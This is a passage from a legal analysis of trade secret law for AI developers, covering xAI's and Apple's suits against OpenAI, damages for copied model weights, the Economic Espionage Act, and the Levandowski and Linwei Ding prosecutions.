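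Even if Li disclosed secrets in his presentation without any encouragement, OpenAI would not be liable unless its engineers knew, or had reason to know, that they were hearing secrets, and xAI alleged no facts to show that they did. Lin found that xAI had at most described OpenAI passively receiving information, which is not misappropriation (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*).

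This seems right for an ordinary interview, but a careful competitor could exploit it by asking open questions and hoping that nervous candidates say too much. The words "reason to know" provide some protection against this. If a candidate shows slides marked confidential or reads out results from an unreleased model, the interviewers would have trouble claiming that they suspected nothing. But a plaintiff would have to learn what was on the slides, and the people who saw them usually work for the defendant.

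xAI makes a similar complaint on appeal. It gave notice on 13 July 2026 and filed its opening brief in the Ninth Circuit on 24 August. The brief argues that Lin set "an impossibly high bar" and was "supplying a roadmap for bad actors to evade liability", according to MLex's *xAI asks US appeals court to reverse dismissal of trade secret case* (2026).

On the day xAI announced its appeal, OpenAI asked Judge Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal fees. The DTSA allows this if the plaintiff sued in bad faith. OpenAI contends that xAI sued to keep its employees from moving to OpenAI, not to protect legitimate secrets, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI seeks $1M in fees, accuses xAI of bad-faith trade secrets suit* (2026). To prove bad faith, OpenAI would have to show more than that xAI lost the case or that its allegations were weak.

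### Proving that a competitor used the secret

If the case had continued, xAI would have had to prove that its code or methods had ended up in OpenAI's models. In an older kind of case, the evidence is often visible from outside, as when a salesman leaves with a customer list and his new employer starts calling the customers. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes a dispute in which the defendant's software had the same odd bugs as the plaintiff's, which suggested that someone had copied the code. A stolen training method leaves no such obvious sign, because leading developers all improve their models every few months and an outsider can't easily tell which improvement came from a rival's method.

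A plaintiff can prove use by showing that the defendant developed its technology too quickly to have done so independently. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), the former chief executive of a self-driving car company had started a competitor, AllRide. Ten weeks after another key employee left WeRide, AllRide publicly demonstrated advanced driving abilities. WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed them independently in that time, and the court granted a preliminary injunction. AllRide had also mounted its radar at the front of the roof, as WeRide did, although most competitors mounted theirs elsewhere.

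The same argument could work against a small company that releases a leading model despite having few chips and no record of large training runs. It would be far weaker against a developer like OpenAI, which has enough staff and computing power that it could have found the method itself.

Stolen weights should be easier to trace than stolen methods. A copied model gives the same answers as the original, including the same strange mistakes, unless the thief trains it further. Even then, some of the original's behavior may remain. If the case reaches discovery, an expert can compare the two models' weights number by number. That comparison would show much less if the rival had only used the stolen model to generate training data for a new one, because the new model would have different weights.

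The owner may also have to prove that outsiders could not have lawfully discovered the secret. In July 2026 the Ninth Circuit overturned a $40 million verdict for Comet Technologies against XP Power and ordered a new trial. The trial judge had wrongly told the jury that XP had to prove that outsiders could have lawfully discovered the secrets, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict*.

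The DTSA gives a developer three years to sue from the day it discovered the misappropriation, or should have discovered it with reasonable diligence. The three years do not restart each time a competitor uses the secret again, because the act treats continuing misappropriation as a single claim. xAI sued OpenAI within months of the departures, so it could have investigated before suing for far longer than the six months it later requested. But a company that delays after becoming suspicious will struggle to persuade a judge that it needs an urgent order, and the evidence may disappear.

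### Apple v. OpenAI and other suits

In July 2026, Apple sued OpenAI, io Products (a hardware startup OpenAI had bought) and two former Apple employees over the alleged theft of confidential hardware information. Apple alleges that one former employee kept a company laptop and exploited an authentication bug to download dozens of confidential hardware files, according to The Irish Times' *Apple sues OpenAI and two former employees for alleged theft* (2026). OpenAI has said it knows of no evidence that the complaint has merit.

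In August Apple said it had reason to believe that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information when they left for OpenAI. It called this "misappropriation at the organizational level", according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*. After *xAI v. OpenAI*, the number of employees is unlikely to be enough without evidence of what OpenAI did. The Dispute Index's *Apple sues OpenAI over trade secrets taken by former employees* (2026) reports that the defendants have agreed to a forensic inspection, so Apple may be better placed to find that evidence than xAI, whose case never reached that stage.

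OpenAI has since made a similar accusation against Apple. Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple* reports that in October OpenAI told the court that one of its former employees had taken confidential files about an unreleased AI product and given the information to Apple. OpenAI asked for time to investigate and perhaps file counterclaims. Companies that constantly hire from each other have to consider that any argument they make as plaintiffs may be used against them when they are defendants.

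Some of these suits concern customer information rather than technology. Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, sued its competitor Mercor in September 2025, alleging that a former employee had taken more than 100 confidential documents, many of them about Scale AI's customers.

### What a copied $500 million model is worth in court

The DTSA lets an owner recover its actual loss, plus any unjust enrichment of the defendant not already counted in that loss. The court can instead award a reasonable royalty, roughly what the two sides would have agreed on for a license. If the misappropriation was willful and malicious, the court can add exemplary (punitive) damages of up to twice the compensation, for a total of up to three times the compensation.

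Suppose a developer spent $500 million training a model. Engineer A takes the weights to a rival, which sells access to the copied model for a year before the developer finds out. The developer still has its own copy and most of its customers. It has lost $60 million in profits from customers who switched, and the rival has made another $40 million from people who would never have bought from the developer. These add up to $100 million, or $300 million with the maximum exemplary damages.

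The developer would rather claim the $500 million that the rival saved on training, but courts disagree about whether it can. In *Syntel v. TriZetto* (2023), a jury found that Syntel, an IT contractor, had misappropriated 104 trade secrets in TriZetto's health insurance software. It awarded TriZetto about $285 million for the development costs that Syntel had avoided. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, upheld the finding of misappropriation but threw out the award because TriZetto had suffered no compensable harm beyond its actual loss, according to Justia's summary, *Syntel Sterling Best Shores Mauritius, Ltd., et al. v. The TriZetto Grp* (2023). Mondaq's *Second Circuit Vacates Jury Award on Grounds That Damages Theory Lacked Evidence* explains that the court thought this kind of award suited cases where the theft had damaged or destroyed the secret's value. TriZetto won $70 million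 in lost profits at a second trial on damages.

The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, took the opposite view in November 2025. Tata Consultancy Services had misused secrets in insurance software belonging to Computer Sciences Corporation (CSC). The court upheld $56 million for the costs Tata avoided and $112 million in exemplary damages, though CSC had not proved an actual loss, according to IPWatchdog's *Unjust Enrichment Under the DTSA* (2026). The Supreme Court declined Tata's request to settle the question, as Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Allows Circuit Split to Persist* reports. Farella's *Recovering Avoided Costs as Damages (Part 2)?* puts the Seventh Circuit on the same side as the Fifth, but does not place the Ninth Circuit, where many AI developers would sue, on either side.

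Even in Texas, the rival would contest the $500 million figure. Damages would depend on what the rival saved, which may be less than what the developer spent. If better methods still halve the necessary computing power every eight months, as they did until 2023, and computing power were the only cost, a rival that trained an equal model a year later would have spent about $177 million.

| How a court measures the harm | Compensation | With maximum exemplary damages |
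|---|---|---|
| Developer's lost profits plus the rival's other profits | $100 million | $300 million |
| Training costs avoided, at the developer's original cost | $500 million | $1.5 billion |
| Training costs avoided, at the rival's cost a year later | $177 million | $530 million |

This disagreement matters most for secrets like copied weights, because the thief saves an enormous sum while the owner keeps the original and may lose few sales. The Second Circuit's rule stops an owner from collecting far more than it lost, but under it a company caught stealing a model might pay much less than an honest competitor spent training one. If the rival had posted the weights online and ended their secrecy, the developer could ask for the avoided costs even under *Syntel*, because that would have destroyed the secret's value.

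A large award can also make it harder to get a permanent injunction. In the *Tata* case, the Fifth Circuit held that a defendant that has paid damages for the development costs it avoided must be free to keep using the technology it built, according to 600 Camp's *Injunction, Modified* (2025). By the same reasoning, a rival that had paid the full $500 million might argue that it could keep the products it had built with the stolen model. A developer that mainly wants to stop its rival from using the model may prefer a smaller award and a stronger injunction. One medical device company won $452 million from a jury and ended up in 2025 with $59.4 million and a permanent injunction, according to IPWatchdog's *Trade Secret Misappropriation* (2025).

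### When the theft or the sales happen abroad

Section 1837 is in the same chapter of the US Code as the DTSA. It extends the chapter to conduct abroad if the offender is a US citizen, a permanent resident or an organization formed under US law, or if someone committed "an act in furtherance of the offense" in the United States. Congress wrote the section in 1996 for the criminal offenses, so it was unclear whether the civil claim also covered conduct abroad.

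In July 2024 the Seventh Circuit became the first federal appeals court to hold that private claims under the Defend Trade Secrets Act can cover conduct abroad. Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, had poached three Motorola engineers with well-paid jobs, and they brought Motorola's secrets with them. Hytera then sold radios around the world that were based on the secrets, and displayed them at a trade show in the United States. The court counted the trade show as a domestic act that furthered the misappropriation, according to Mintz's *Trade Secret Thieves Beware* (2024). Motorola could therefore claim for Hytera's sales anywhere in the world, and the court upheld an award of $407 million.

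Transnational Litigation Blog's *More Thoughts on the Seventh Circuit's Motorola Decision* (2024) criticizes the court for moving so easily from the criminal provision to the civil one. The Supreme Court generally presumes that US statutes do not apply abroad unless Congress clearly provides otherwise, and other appeals courts may read section 1837 more narrowly.

The buyer's location should matter little under *Motorola* if the weights were stolen from a data center in California. Engineer C, who passed weights to a company backed by a foreign state, committed an act in furtherance of the offense by copying them in the United States. The developer could therefore seek damages for that company's sales in Asia or Europe, though it might never collect them.

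The section is harder to apply if the employee works in a London office, is not American, and copies the weights from a server in Norway for a European startup. The developer would need a later act in the United States. If the startup demonstrated the model at a conference in San Francisco or sold access to American customers, that would probably be enough under *Motorola*. If the startup stayed out of the United States, the developer might have to rely on British or Norwegian law.

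## Theft of trade secrets as a federal crime, and the Levandowski case

A developer can sue a former employee itself, but it can only ask the government to prosecute. Federal prosecutors can charge the employee under section 1832 of the Economic Espionage Act, but they have to prove what the employee knew and intended as well as what the employee did.

### What prosecutors must prove

Under section 1832, as it stands in the U.S. Code (2021), the prosecution must show that:

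- the information was a trade secret;
- the defendant knowingly took, copied, uploaded or sent it without authorization, or received it knowing that someone had stolen it;
- the defendant meant to turn it to the economic benefit of someone other than the owner;
- the defendant intended to injure the owner, or knew that the theft would do so;
- the secret related to a product or service used in interstate or foreign commerce, or intended for such use.

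According to the Congressional Research Service, the crime does not require that anyone actually benefit or that the owner actually be injured. The defendant need only have intended someone to benefit, and that person can be the thief. On injury, a House report on the 1996 bill explained that the defendant need only know "to a practical certainty" that the owner will suffer some disadvantage. An engineer who takes a model to a competitor could hardly claim not to know that the owner would be put at a disadvantage.

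The intended benefit must be economic, however, so someone who copies weights only to embarrass the developer has not committed this crime. The case is harder when someone posts them online because they believe AI should be free, since they probably expect businesses to use the model.

Courts disagree about how much the defendant must know about the information. The Justice Department says the defendant only has to know that it is proprietary, meaning that it belongs to someone else. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, took much the same view in *United States v. You* (2023). But in *United States v. Chung* (2009), a trial judge in California required proof that the defendant knew the information was a trade secret. The disagreement makes little difference for weights, which no employee could mistake for public information. It could matter for a training technique, since a researcher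 might honestly believe that the field already knew it.

The Justice Department also argues that section 1832 covers secrets an employee has memorized. But its manual for prosecutors recommends finding physical evidence of copying where possible, because without it the defendant can respond that "great minds think alike". If prosecutors find none, the manual suggests that the company may do better to bring a civil suit. Researcher B, who took no file, could therefore lose a civil suit without being prosecuted.

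Besides prison, an individual faces a fine of up to $250,000 or twice the gain or loss from the crime, whichever is greater. The judge must also order restitution to the victim. Because a public trial could expose the secret, the act lets the judge order everyone involved to keep it confidential.

### Attempt and conspiracy

An attempt carries the same maximum penalty as a completed theft. A person is guilty of an attempt if they intend to commit the crime and take a substantial step toward it. If a developer's security staff cut off an upload of weights halfway through, the engineer who started it has probably attempted to steal them.

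A person can be guilty of attempting to steal a trade secret even if the secret doesn't exist. In *United States v. Hsu* (1998), the Third Circuit held that guilt depends on the circumstances as the defendant believes them to be. The Sixth Circuit applied the same rule in *United States v. Yang* (2002) to defendants who wrongly thought an employee was passing them his company's secrets. The FBI could therefore offer a suspected buyer a file of random numbers labeled as the weights of an unreleased model, without the developer having to risk the real file. The Seventh Circuit was more cautious in *United States v. Lange* (2002). It doubted that selling public information could be an attempt just because the seller misunderstood what a trade secret was, but it did not have to decide the point.

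A conspiracy requires an agreement to steal the secret and an act by at least one conspirator to carry it out. Suppose Engineer A agrees with a manager at the rival to bring the weights, and the manager then opens a storage account to receive them. Both are guilty of conspiracy even if A never copies the file.

### Models that a developer keeps for its own use

The required link to commerce once led a court to free a man who had plainly taken his employer's code. Sergey Aleynikov was a programmer at Goldman Sachs, where he worked on a system that made large numbers of trades in fractions of a second. In 2009 he accepted a job at Teza, a startup that wanted to build a similar system and offered him over $1 million a year, up from $400,000 at Goldman.

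According to the Second Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Aleynikov* (2012), Aleynikov encrypted more than 500,000 lines of Goldman's code on his last day there, just before his going-away party, and uploaded them to a server in Germany. He then deleted the encryption program and his command history. The FBI arrested him a month later, a jury convicted him under section 1832, and the trial judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison.

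The Second Circuit reversed the conviction the day after it heard his appeal. At the time, section 1832 covered only secrets related to a product "produced for or placed in" interstate or foreign commerce. The government argued that Goldman had produced the system for commerce, because its whole purpose was to trade on national markets. The court replied that almost any product would meet that test. It took "placed in" to mean products already on the market and "produced for" to mean those still being developed for it, such as prototypes. Goldman never intended to sell or license its system, and its profits depended on nobody else having it. The act therefore did not protect some of the tools that companies guarded most closely.

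Judge Guido Calabresi joined the decision but doubted that Congress had meant to exempt this kind of theft, and he hoped it would rewrite the provision. Congress did so that December. The provision now requires only that the secret relate to a product "used in" or meant for interstate or foreign commerce, and it now also covers services.

The Second Circuit soon limited its own ruling on the old wording. Samarth Agrawal, a trader at Société Générale, had copied and printed thousands of pages of trading code, according to Crowell & Moring's *Second Circuit Affirms Conviction for Theft of Computer Code* (2013). In *United States v. Agrawal*, the majority upheld his conviction by treating the securities traded with the code's help as the product, rather than the trading system. Judge Rosemary Pooler dissented, objecting that the majority had in effect applied the new wording retroactively.

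Most AI models easily meet the current test. A model that customers pay to use is part of a service in commerce, and an unreleased model that the developer plans to sell is intended for use in commerce. If a developer keeps its best model for its own staff to use in writing code for its products or generating training data for models it sells, the weights relate to those products. A model used to trade securities closely resembles Goldman's system, which the amendment brought within the law.

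The hardest case would be a purely experimental model that contributes to nothing the developer sells. A defense lawyer could argue that "used in" commerce must be narrower than "affecting commerce", a phrase that courts read as invoking Congress's full power over the economy and that Congress still did not use. Prosecutors could reply that a developer runs such experiments to improve its next product. They would usually be right, because few companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a model without a commercial purpose.

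### Is Engineer A guilty?

Engineer A, who copied the newest model's weights to a personal cloud account and then joined a rival, has probably committed theft of trade secrets. The developer guarded the weights, A had no permission to upload them, and the developer sells the model or soon will. The dispute would be about intent, because prosecutors must prove that A meant someone other than the developer to profit from the copy. In a civil case, A may be liable simply for making it. A could claim that the file was a souvenir, or a backup that A forgot to delete.

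A jury has to infer intent from what people do. The job with a rival would count against A, as would a message offering the weights, an attempt like Aleynikov's to erase the evidence, or a record of A opening the file after changing jobs. If A never opened the file or mentioned it to anyone, a jury might reasonably acquit.

The rival commits the crime of receiving the weights only if it knows that A stole them, whereas "reason to know" is enough under the DTSA.

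### The files Levandowski copied

Anthony Levandowski was a founding member of Google's self-driving car project, which became a separate company, Waymo, in December 2016. He led the team that built the project's lidar, a sensor that uses reflected laser pulses to measure the shape and distance of nearby objects. In the summer of 2015 he told a colleague that it would be nice to start a new company and that Uber would be interested in buying their team.

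Judge William Alsup reconstructed the events of the following months in an early order in the civil case, *Waymo LLC v. Uber Technologies, Inc.* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2017). On 11 December 2015 Levandowski downloaded more than 14,000 files (9.7 gigabytes) from a password-protected server that held the project's hardware designs. Three days later he connected a portable storage device to his work laptop for about eight hours. On 18 December he wiped the laptop by installing a new operating system.

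In January 2016 Levandowski copied more documents from Google Drive and told a colleague that he planned to "replicate" the lidar at his new company. He resigned without notice on 27 January. That August Uber bought his startup, Otto, for about $680 million and put him in charge of its self-driving work.

Google did not discover the downloads until around October 2016, while investigating why so many employees had followed Levandowski. In December a supplier mistakenly sent a Waymo employee drawings of a circuit board for Uber. Waymo thought the board looked very much like its own and sued Uber in February 2017. A weights file the size of DeepSeek V3's would be about 70 times as large as everything Levandowski took from the server, so an AI developer should have a better chance of noticing the download in time.

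### Waymo v. Uber

Levandowski was the most important witness in Waymo's suit, though he was not a defendant. He refused to answer most questions, citing his right under the Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution not to incriminate himself. Uber said searches of its servers had found none of the files. Alsup was not reassured, since Levandowski could have consulted the files on his own laptop at home. Alsup wrote that such misuse "might be virtually untraceable".

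On 11 May 2017 Alsup granted a preliminary injunction. He found that Uber knew or should have known about the files when it hired Levandowski. Uber's then-current lidar also positioned its laser diodes exactly as Waymo's did. Alsup did not believe an Uber engineer's testimony that this choice was unimportant and just "easy to type". He also criticized Waymo for claiming 121 trade secrets, some of which were general engineering principles, including one he called "Optics 101".

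Alsup therefore declined to halt Uber's self-driving program. He ordered Uber to remove Levandowski from lidar work, get the files back, and account under oath for everyone who had seen or heard any part of them. He also referred the case to the Justice Department to investigate possible theft, as Fortune (2017) reported. Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, a law professor quoted by Stanford Law School, called the referral highly unusual. Uber fired Levandowski later that month.

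Waymo's case against Uber went to trial in February 2018, and the companies settled within days. According to Fortune (2018), Uber gave Waymo 0.34% of its equity, worth about $245 million at a $72 billion valuation. Axios' *Stunner* (2018) pointed out that investors had recently bought Uber stock at a much lower price. Uber also agreed to keep Waymo's confidential information out of its hardware and software. In earlier talks, Waymo had sought at least $1 billion, an independent monitor and an apology, according to Carrier Management (2018). Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, expressed "regret" but denied that any trade secrets had reached the company.

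### The arbitration, the plea and the sentence

Google pursued Levandowski himself in private arbitration under his employment agreements. The arbitrators found that he had broken his contract by recruiting colleagues for his startup. They awarded Google $179 million, most of it repayment of a $120 million bonus. The award was about 210 times the criminal fine and restitution that a judge later imposed on him. He filed for bankruptcy in March 2020, according to Bloomberg's *Former Google Engineer Levandowski to Plead Guilty to Theft*.

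By then he was also facing a criminal trial. In August 2019 a grand jury had charged him with 33 counts of theft and attempted theft of trade secrets, one for each file listed in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Anthony Scott Levandowski* (2019). Twenty-six were hardware design files from the server, and seven were documents from Google Drive. Google was not yet selling self-driving cars, but the amended commerce element still applied because, as the indictment alleged, the cars were "intended for use" in interstate commerce.

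Levandowski at first pleaded not guilty. Two weeks after filing for bankruptcy, he agreed to plead guilty to only the last count, which concerned a document that tracked the project's goals and progress in late 2015. He admitted that he had downloaded it to benefit himself and Uber and had opened it after resigning, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Uber Self-Driving Car Executive Signs Agreement To Plead Guilty*. He also accepted that a reasonable estimate of the loss was up to $1.5 million. The federal sentencing guidelines take the loss into account.

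In return, prosecutors agreed to drop the other 32 counts and recommend no more than 30 months in prison, according to The Star's *Former Uber self-driving head Levandowski agrees to plea deal over Google secrets* (2020). They eventually asked for 27 months. Levandowski asked for home confinement because of COVID-19 infections in prisons.

Alsup, who had also taken over the criminal case, sentenced Levandowski on 4 August 2020 to 18 months in prison, fined him $95,000 and ordered him to pay Waymo $756,499.22 in restitution. According to the U.S. Department of Justice, Alsup called the case "the biggest trade secret crime I have ever seen". He let Levandowski stay out of prison until the danger from the pandemic had eased.

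The proceedings grew out of the same departure, but they settled different questions:

| Proceeding | What it established | What it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction against Uber, May 2017 | Levandowski very probably still had the files, and there were "serious questions" about whether Uber had used some of Waymo's secrets | Whether Uber had in fact misappropriated anything |
| Settlement, February 2018 | Nothing about who was right, since the companies agreed terms before the jury reached a verdict | Whether Waymo's secrets ever reached Uber |
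| Arbitration award | Levandowski broke his contract by recruiting Google's employees | Whether he stole trade secrets |
| Guilty plea, 2020 | One tracking document was a trade secret, and he stole it to benefit himself and Uber | Whether the hardware designs were trade secrets, and whether Uber used any of them |

### Suing and prosecuting over the same theft

Waymo's civil case gave prosecutors a head start. The indictment largely matched what Waymo had alleged two years earlier, according to The Irish Times' *Ex-Google engineer indicted for stealing self-driving car secrets*. A company that investigates a theft carefully can do much of the prosecutors' early work.

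But the possibility of prosecution also made the civil case harder. Levandowski had good reason to stay silent, so Waymo could not find out what he had done with the files. It asked Alsup to infer from his silence that he had used them at Uber. Alsup declined at that stage, partly because Waymo had insisted on a quick hearing. He directed Uber to use its full authority as an employer to get the files back. He wrote that the Fifth Amendment did not excuse Uber from doing so, because a private company may threaten to fire an employee who won't cooperate.

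The civil case was also much faster. Waymo got its injunction 11 weeks after suing, whereas Levandowski was sentenced more than four and a half years after he copied the files. A stolen AI training method could be obsolete well before a judge sentenced the thief.

### The employer's promise to pay

Uber anticipated a possible lawsuit from Google. Before its purchase of Otto closed, it hired a forensics firm to examine Levandowski's files and devices, and it signed an agreement with him to cooperate in the defense. It also promised to indemnify him, covering his costs if Google brought claims against him. An insider with such a promise has less reason to fear a civil suit, because someone else is supposed to pay.

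Rosenblatt (2020), in *Ex-Uber exec gets 18-month prison term for trade theft from Google*, reported that Uber had abandoned its promise of legal cover and that the $680 million stock-based deal had never paid out. Levandowski took the indemnity dispute to the bankruptcy court. In 2022, Uber finally agreed to pay a substantial part of a settlement with Google, which left Levandowski to pay between $25 million and $30 million himself.

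Engineer A would be unwise to rely on a rival's offer of protection, since the rival may have good reason to disown A once the theft is discovered. Even if the rival keeps its word, it can only protect A financially. The grand jury charged only Levandowski, although he later admitted that he had meant to benefit Uber as well as himself.

### The pardon

Levandowski never went to prison. The pandemic had delayed the start of his sentence, as SiliconANGLE (2021) reported, and President Donald Trump pardoned him on 20 January 2021, the last day of Trump's first term. The White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary Regarding Executive Grants of Clemency* (2021) named 13 supporters of the pardon, including the investor Peter Thiel and Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defense company Anduril. It described the crime as "a single criminal count arising from civil litigation" and quoted Alsup's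 praise of Levandowski as a "brilliant, groundbreaking engineer that our country needs", but left out Alsup's remark about the scale of the crime.

A presidential pardon covers federal crimes but not private debts, so Levandowski's pardon did not cancel what he owed Google. He had also lost his job at Uber and gone bankrupt, which might be enough to deter many engineers from taking trade secrets. But prosecutors had asked for a prison sentence specifically to deter others, and the pardon removed that sentence.

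Most insiders could not expect the same treatment. Engineer A probably doesn't know anyone who could take the case to the White House. A famous researcher or executive might, and such people often have access to a developer's most valuable secrets. Their careers may also recover. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told Rosenblatt that Silicon Valley has "a short memory of prior sins" when someone can deliver high value. Levandowski had started another company, Pronto, which made safety systems for trucks, by the time he was sentenced.

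## Economic espionage, and the prosecution of Linwei Ding

Levandowski took Google's files to an American company, so his prosecutors never had to consider whether a foreign government would gain from them. When an insider's buyer is abroad, prosecutors may be able to charge economic espionage under section 1831. The crime carries a longer maximum sentence than theft of trade secrets, but it requires a state of mind that can be very hard to prove.

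### How section 1831 differs from section 1832

Economic espionage (section 1831) and trade secret theft (section 1832) involve the same acts, such as knowingly copying, sending or receiving a trade secret without authorization. Section 1831 requires the thief to intend or know that the offense will benefit a foreign government, instrumentality or agent, in place of section 1832's requirements about economic benefit and injury to the owner.

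Section 1831 has no commerce element either. Suppose an employee gives a foreign ministry the weights of a purely experimental model and asks for nothing in return. The employee's lawyer could argue that section 1832 doesn't apply because the model has no link to commerce and nobody meant to profit, but neither argument would help under section 1831.

The thief's motive need not be political, because knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government is enough. An engineer who sells model weights to a foreign government's laboratory purely for the money still knows that the laboratory will benefit.

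The benefit required by section 1831 does not have to be economic. Judge Vince Chhabria, who heard Linwei Ding's case in San Francisco, noted that Congress required an intended economic benefit in section 1832 but only a "benefit" in section 1831. He read the legislative history as suggesting that a reputational, strategic or tactical benefit would count, according to Courthouse News' *Ex-Google employee must face charges of stealing AI secrets*. He also held that the thief did not have to disclose the secret to the foreign government.

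But the benefit must go to the foreign state. A successful AI startup in Shanghai would create jobs and strengthen China's technology industry. If that were enough, almost any theft for a foreign company could be economic espionage. Chhabria therefore required proof of a benefit to the Chinese government, not only to "China as a country" or to Ding himself.

A foreign agent is an officer, employee or other representative of a foreign government. A foreign instrumentality is any body "substantially owned, controlled, sponsored, commanded, managed, or dominated" by a foreign government, as Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* (2026) quotes the act. The act sets no minimum shareholding. A public university or a state-owned chipmaker would normally qualify. A private company in which a city's investment fund holds 5% probably would not, unless the city also directs what the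 company does. "Sponsored" is the vaguest of these terms, and it is unclear how large a grant or subsidy would have to be to count.

The law on foreign states' immunity from American courts also uses the word "instrumentality", but there the term generally requires direct majority ownership by the state. A company can therefore have close enough ties to a government for section 1831 to apply without qualifying for the government's immunity.

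The senators who managed the bill in 1996 wanted prosecutors to use section 1831 sparingly. They advised against applying it to foreign companies without evidence that a foreign government had sponsored or coordinated intelligence activity. But Congress did not put that limit in the statute, and Chhabria refused to read it into the law.

### Is Engineer C guilty?

Engineer C, who passed weights to a company backed by a foreign state, has almost certainly committed theft under section 1832, because the company stands to profit at the developer's expense. Whether C has also committed economic espionage depends on how the state backs the company and what C knew about that backing.

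If the state owned most of the company and C knew that, C is probably guilty even if C only wanted the money. If the state held its shares through an undisclosed fund, C might honestly have believed the buyer was an ordinary private business. But courts can treat a person who deliberately avoids learning an obvious fact as knowing it, so C could not safely avoid finding out who owned the company.

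The order of events also matters. C might have copied the weights in January as protection against being fired, and first heard from the company in June. The copying would not have been for the benefit of a foreign state. But section 1831 also forbids sending a secret, so C could be guilty because of what C knew when sending the file to the company in June.

### What Ding copied

Ding joined Google in May 2019. He worked on software that helped Google's data centers efficiently run graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that many developers use to train AI models. The job gave him permission to read confidential documents about the data centers.

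Ding began copying Google's documents on 21 May 2022, according to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025). He pasted text from them into the Notes app on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded the PDFs to a personal Google Cloud account. A Google security manager testified that this removed information identifying Google as the author and helped Ding get past the company's security systems, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*.

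Prosecutors sorted the trade secrets into seven categories. Three concerned tensor processing units (TPUs), the AI chips that Google designs for itself. These three covered the chips' internal specifications, the machines that hold the chips, and the software that divides work among thousands of them. Two more covered Google's GPU machines and their software, and the last two covered the SmartNIC, a network card that moves data quickly between machines.

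None of the seven categories included model weights. If Ding had taken the weights of Gemini, Google's main AI model, he could have run it on rented chips within days. The documents he took explained how to build and operate the kind of supercomputer used to train such a model. A startup would still have needed engineers, manufacturers and a great deal of money to use them. But a good data center design can stay useful longer than model weights, because it can serve several generations of models, and a new model can make old weights obsolete within months.

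Published counts of what Ding took range from 105 documents to 1,255, mostly because they measure different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 500 files | Confidential files that prosecutors said he had uploaded, in the first version of the case |
| More than 1,000 unique files | Confidential files in his personal account, according to the February 2025 indictment |
| 1,255 documents, or about 14,000 pages | Everything that prosecutors eventually said he had transferred |
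| 105 documents | The documents that prosecutors said contained trade secrets |
| More than 2,000 pages | Pages containing trade secrets, which is probably the combined length of the 105 documents |

Only the first three figures count the same thing, and they rose as the investigation went on. The most important figure at trial was 105, because a document can be confidential without being a trade secret.

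### Two startups and a borrowed badge

Less than a month after the uploads began, the chief executive of Rongshu, a young Chinese company, offered Ding the job of chief technology officer. The salary was about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and stock. Ding spent the winter of 2022–23 in China, where he helped Rongshu raise money from investors. By the end of May 2023 he had founded his own company, Shanghai Zhisuan Technology, and was its chief executive. Zhisuan planned to sell software for managing large clusters of AI chips. Ding did not tell Google about either company.

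In November 2023 Ding gave a 7% stake in Zhisuan to an affiliate of MiraclePlus, a Chinese startup program, in return for investment, and presented the company at MiraclePlus's investor conference in Beijing. He also sent Zhisuan's chat group a document stating that the company had experience with Google's platform of ten thousand chips and "just" had to "replicate and upgrade it".

Google's systems logged file transfers, but the company noticed nothing until 2 December, when Ding uploaded more files from China to a second personal account. He told an investigator that he wanted a record of his work and had no plans to leave. On 8 December he signed a statement that he had deleted every copy, but did not mention the earlier uploads. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing for 7 January 2024. In December he also downloaded the stolen files from his cloud account to his own computer,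 and prosecutors later relied heavily on that download.

Ding resigned on 26 December. About three days later Google learned of his presentation in Beijing, cut off his access and found the uploads in its logs. This was 19 months after the first upload. Security footage showed a colleague scanning Ding's badge at the office entrance on days when he was in China. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

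### The charges, and the attempt to dismiss them

In March 2024 a grand jury indicted Ding on four counts of theft of trade secrets, and the FBI arrested him. In February 2025 a superseding indictment, which replaces an earlier one, added economic espionage. It charged seven counts of theft and seven of economic espionage, one of each for every category of secrets, according to the US Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National*.

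The new evidence about the Chinese state came from the last weeks of 2023. In November, Ding circulated a presentation that cited Chinese government policies on AI. In December, he prepared an application to a Shanghai talent program, one of several Chinese schemes that offer money and facilities to people who bring back expertise from abroad. He wrote that his product would help China build computing infrastructure to match the best in the world. An internal Zhisuan memo that month described plans to sell services to government agencies and public universities.

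Ding asked Chhabria to dismiss the espionage counts, arguing that no government had sponsored or coordinated the theft. Chhabria refused on 11 June 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Ex-Google Engineer Fails to Escape AI Espionage Prosecution*, 2025). In April, however, he had said that he ["can't shake the feeling"](Law360) that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved another country.

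The memo persuaded Chhabria that the case could go to trial, since it suggested that Ding meant to provide services directly to government bodies. Prosecutors also argued that Ding knew of China's ambitions in AI and wanted to advance them. Chhabria thought it "dubious" that Ding had meant to help the Chinese government, as opposed to helping himself through an opportunity it offered.

### The trial

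The trial opened on 12 January 2026. Prosecutors told the jury that the documents would let Ding "skip huge parts of the design process" for a supercomputer that had taken Google over ten years to develop, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer's Intent* (2026). They also matched the dates of his uploads to his business activities. He uploaded more documents when potential investors asked for more technical detail. An FBI agent testified that Ding used a fake email account to impersonate a Google vice president he had listed as a reference.

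Ding's lawyers argued that the documents were not trade secrets. More than 160,000 Google employees and contractors could open many of them, some carried no confidentiality notice, and patents had already disclosed some of the information. A defense expert testified that nobody could replicate Google's technology from the documents and that they had little value to competitors.

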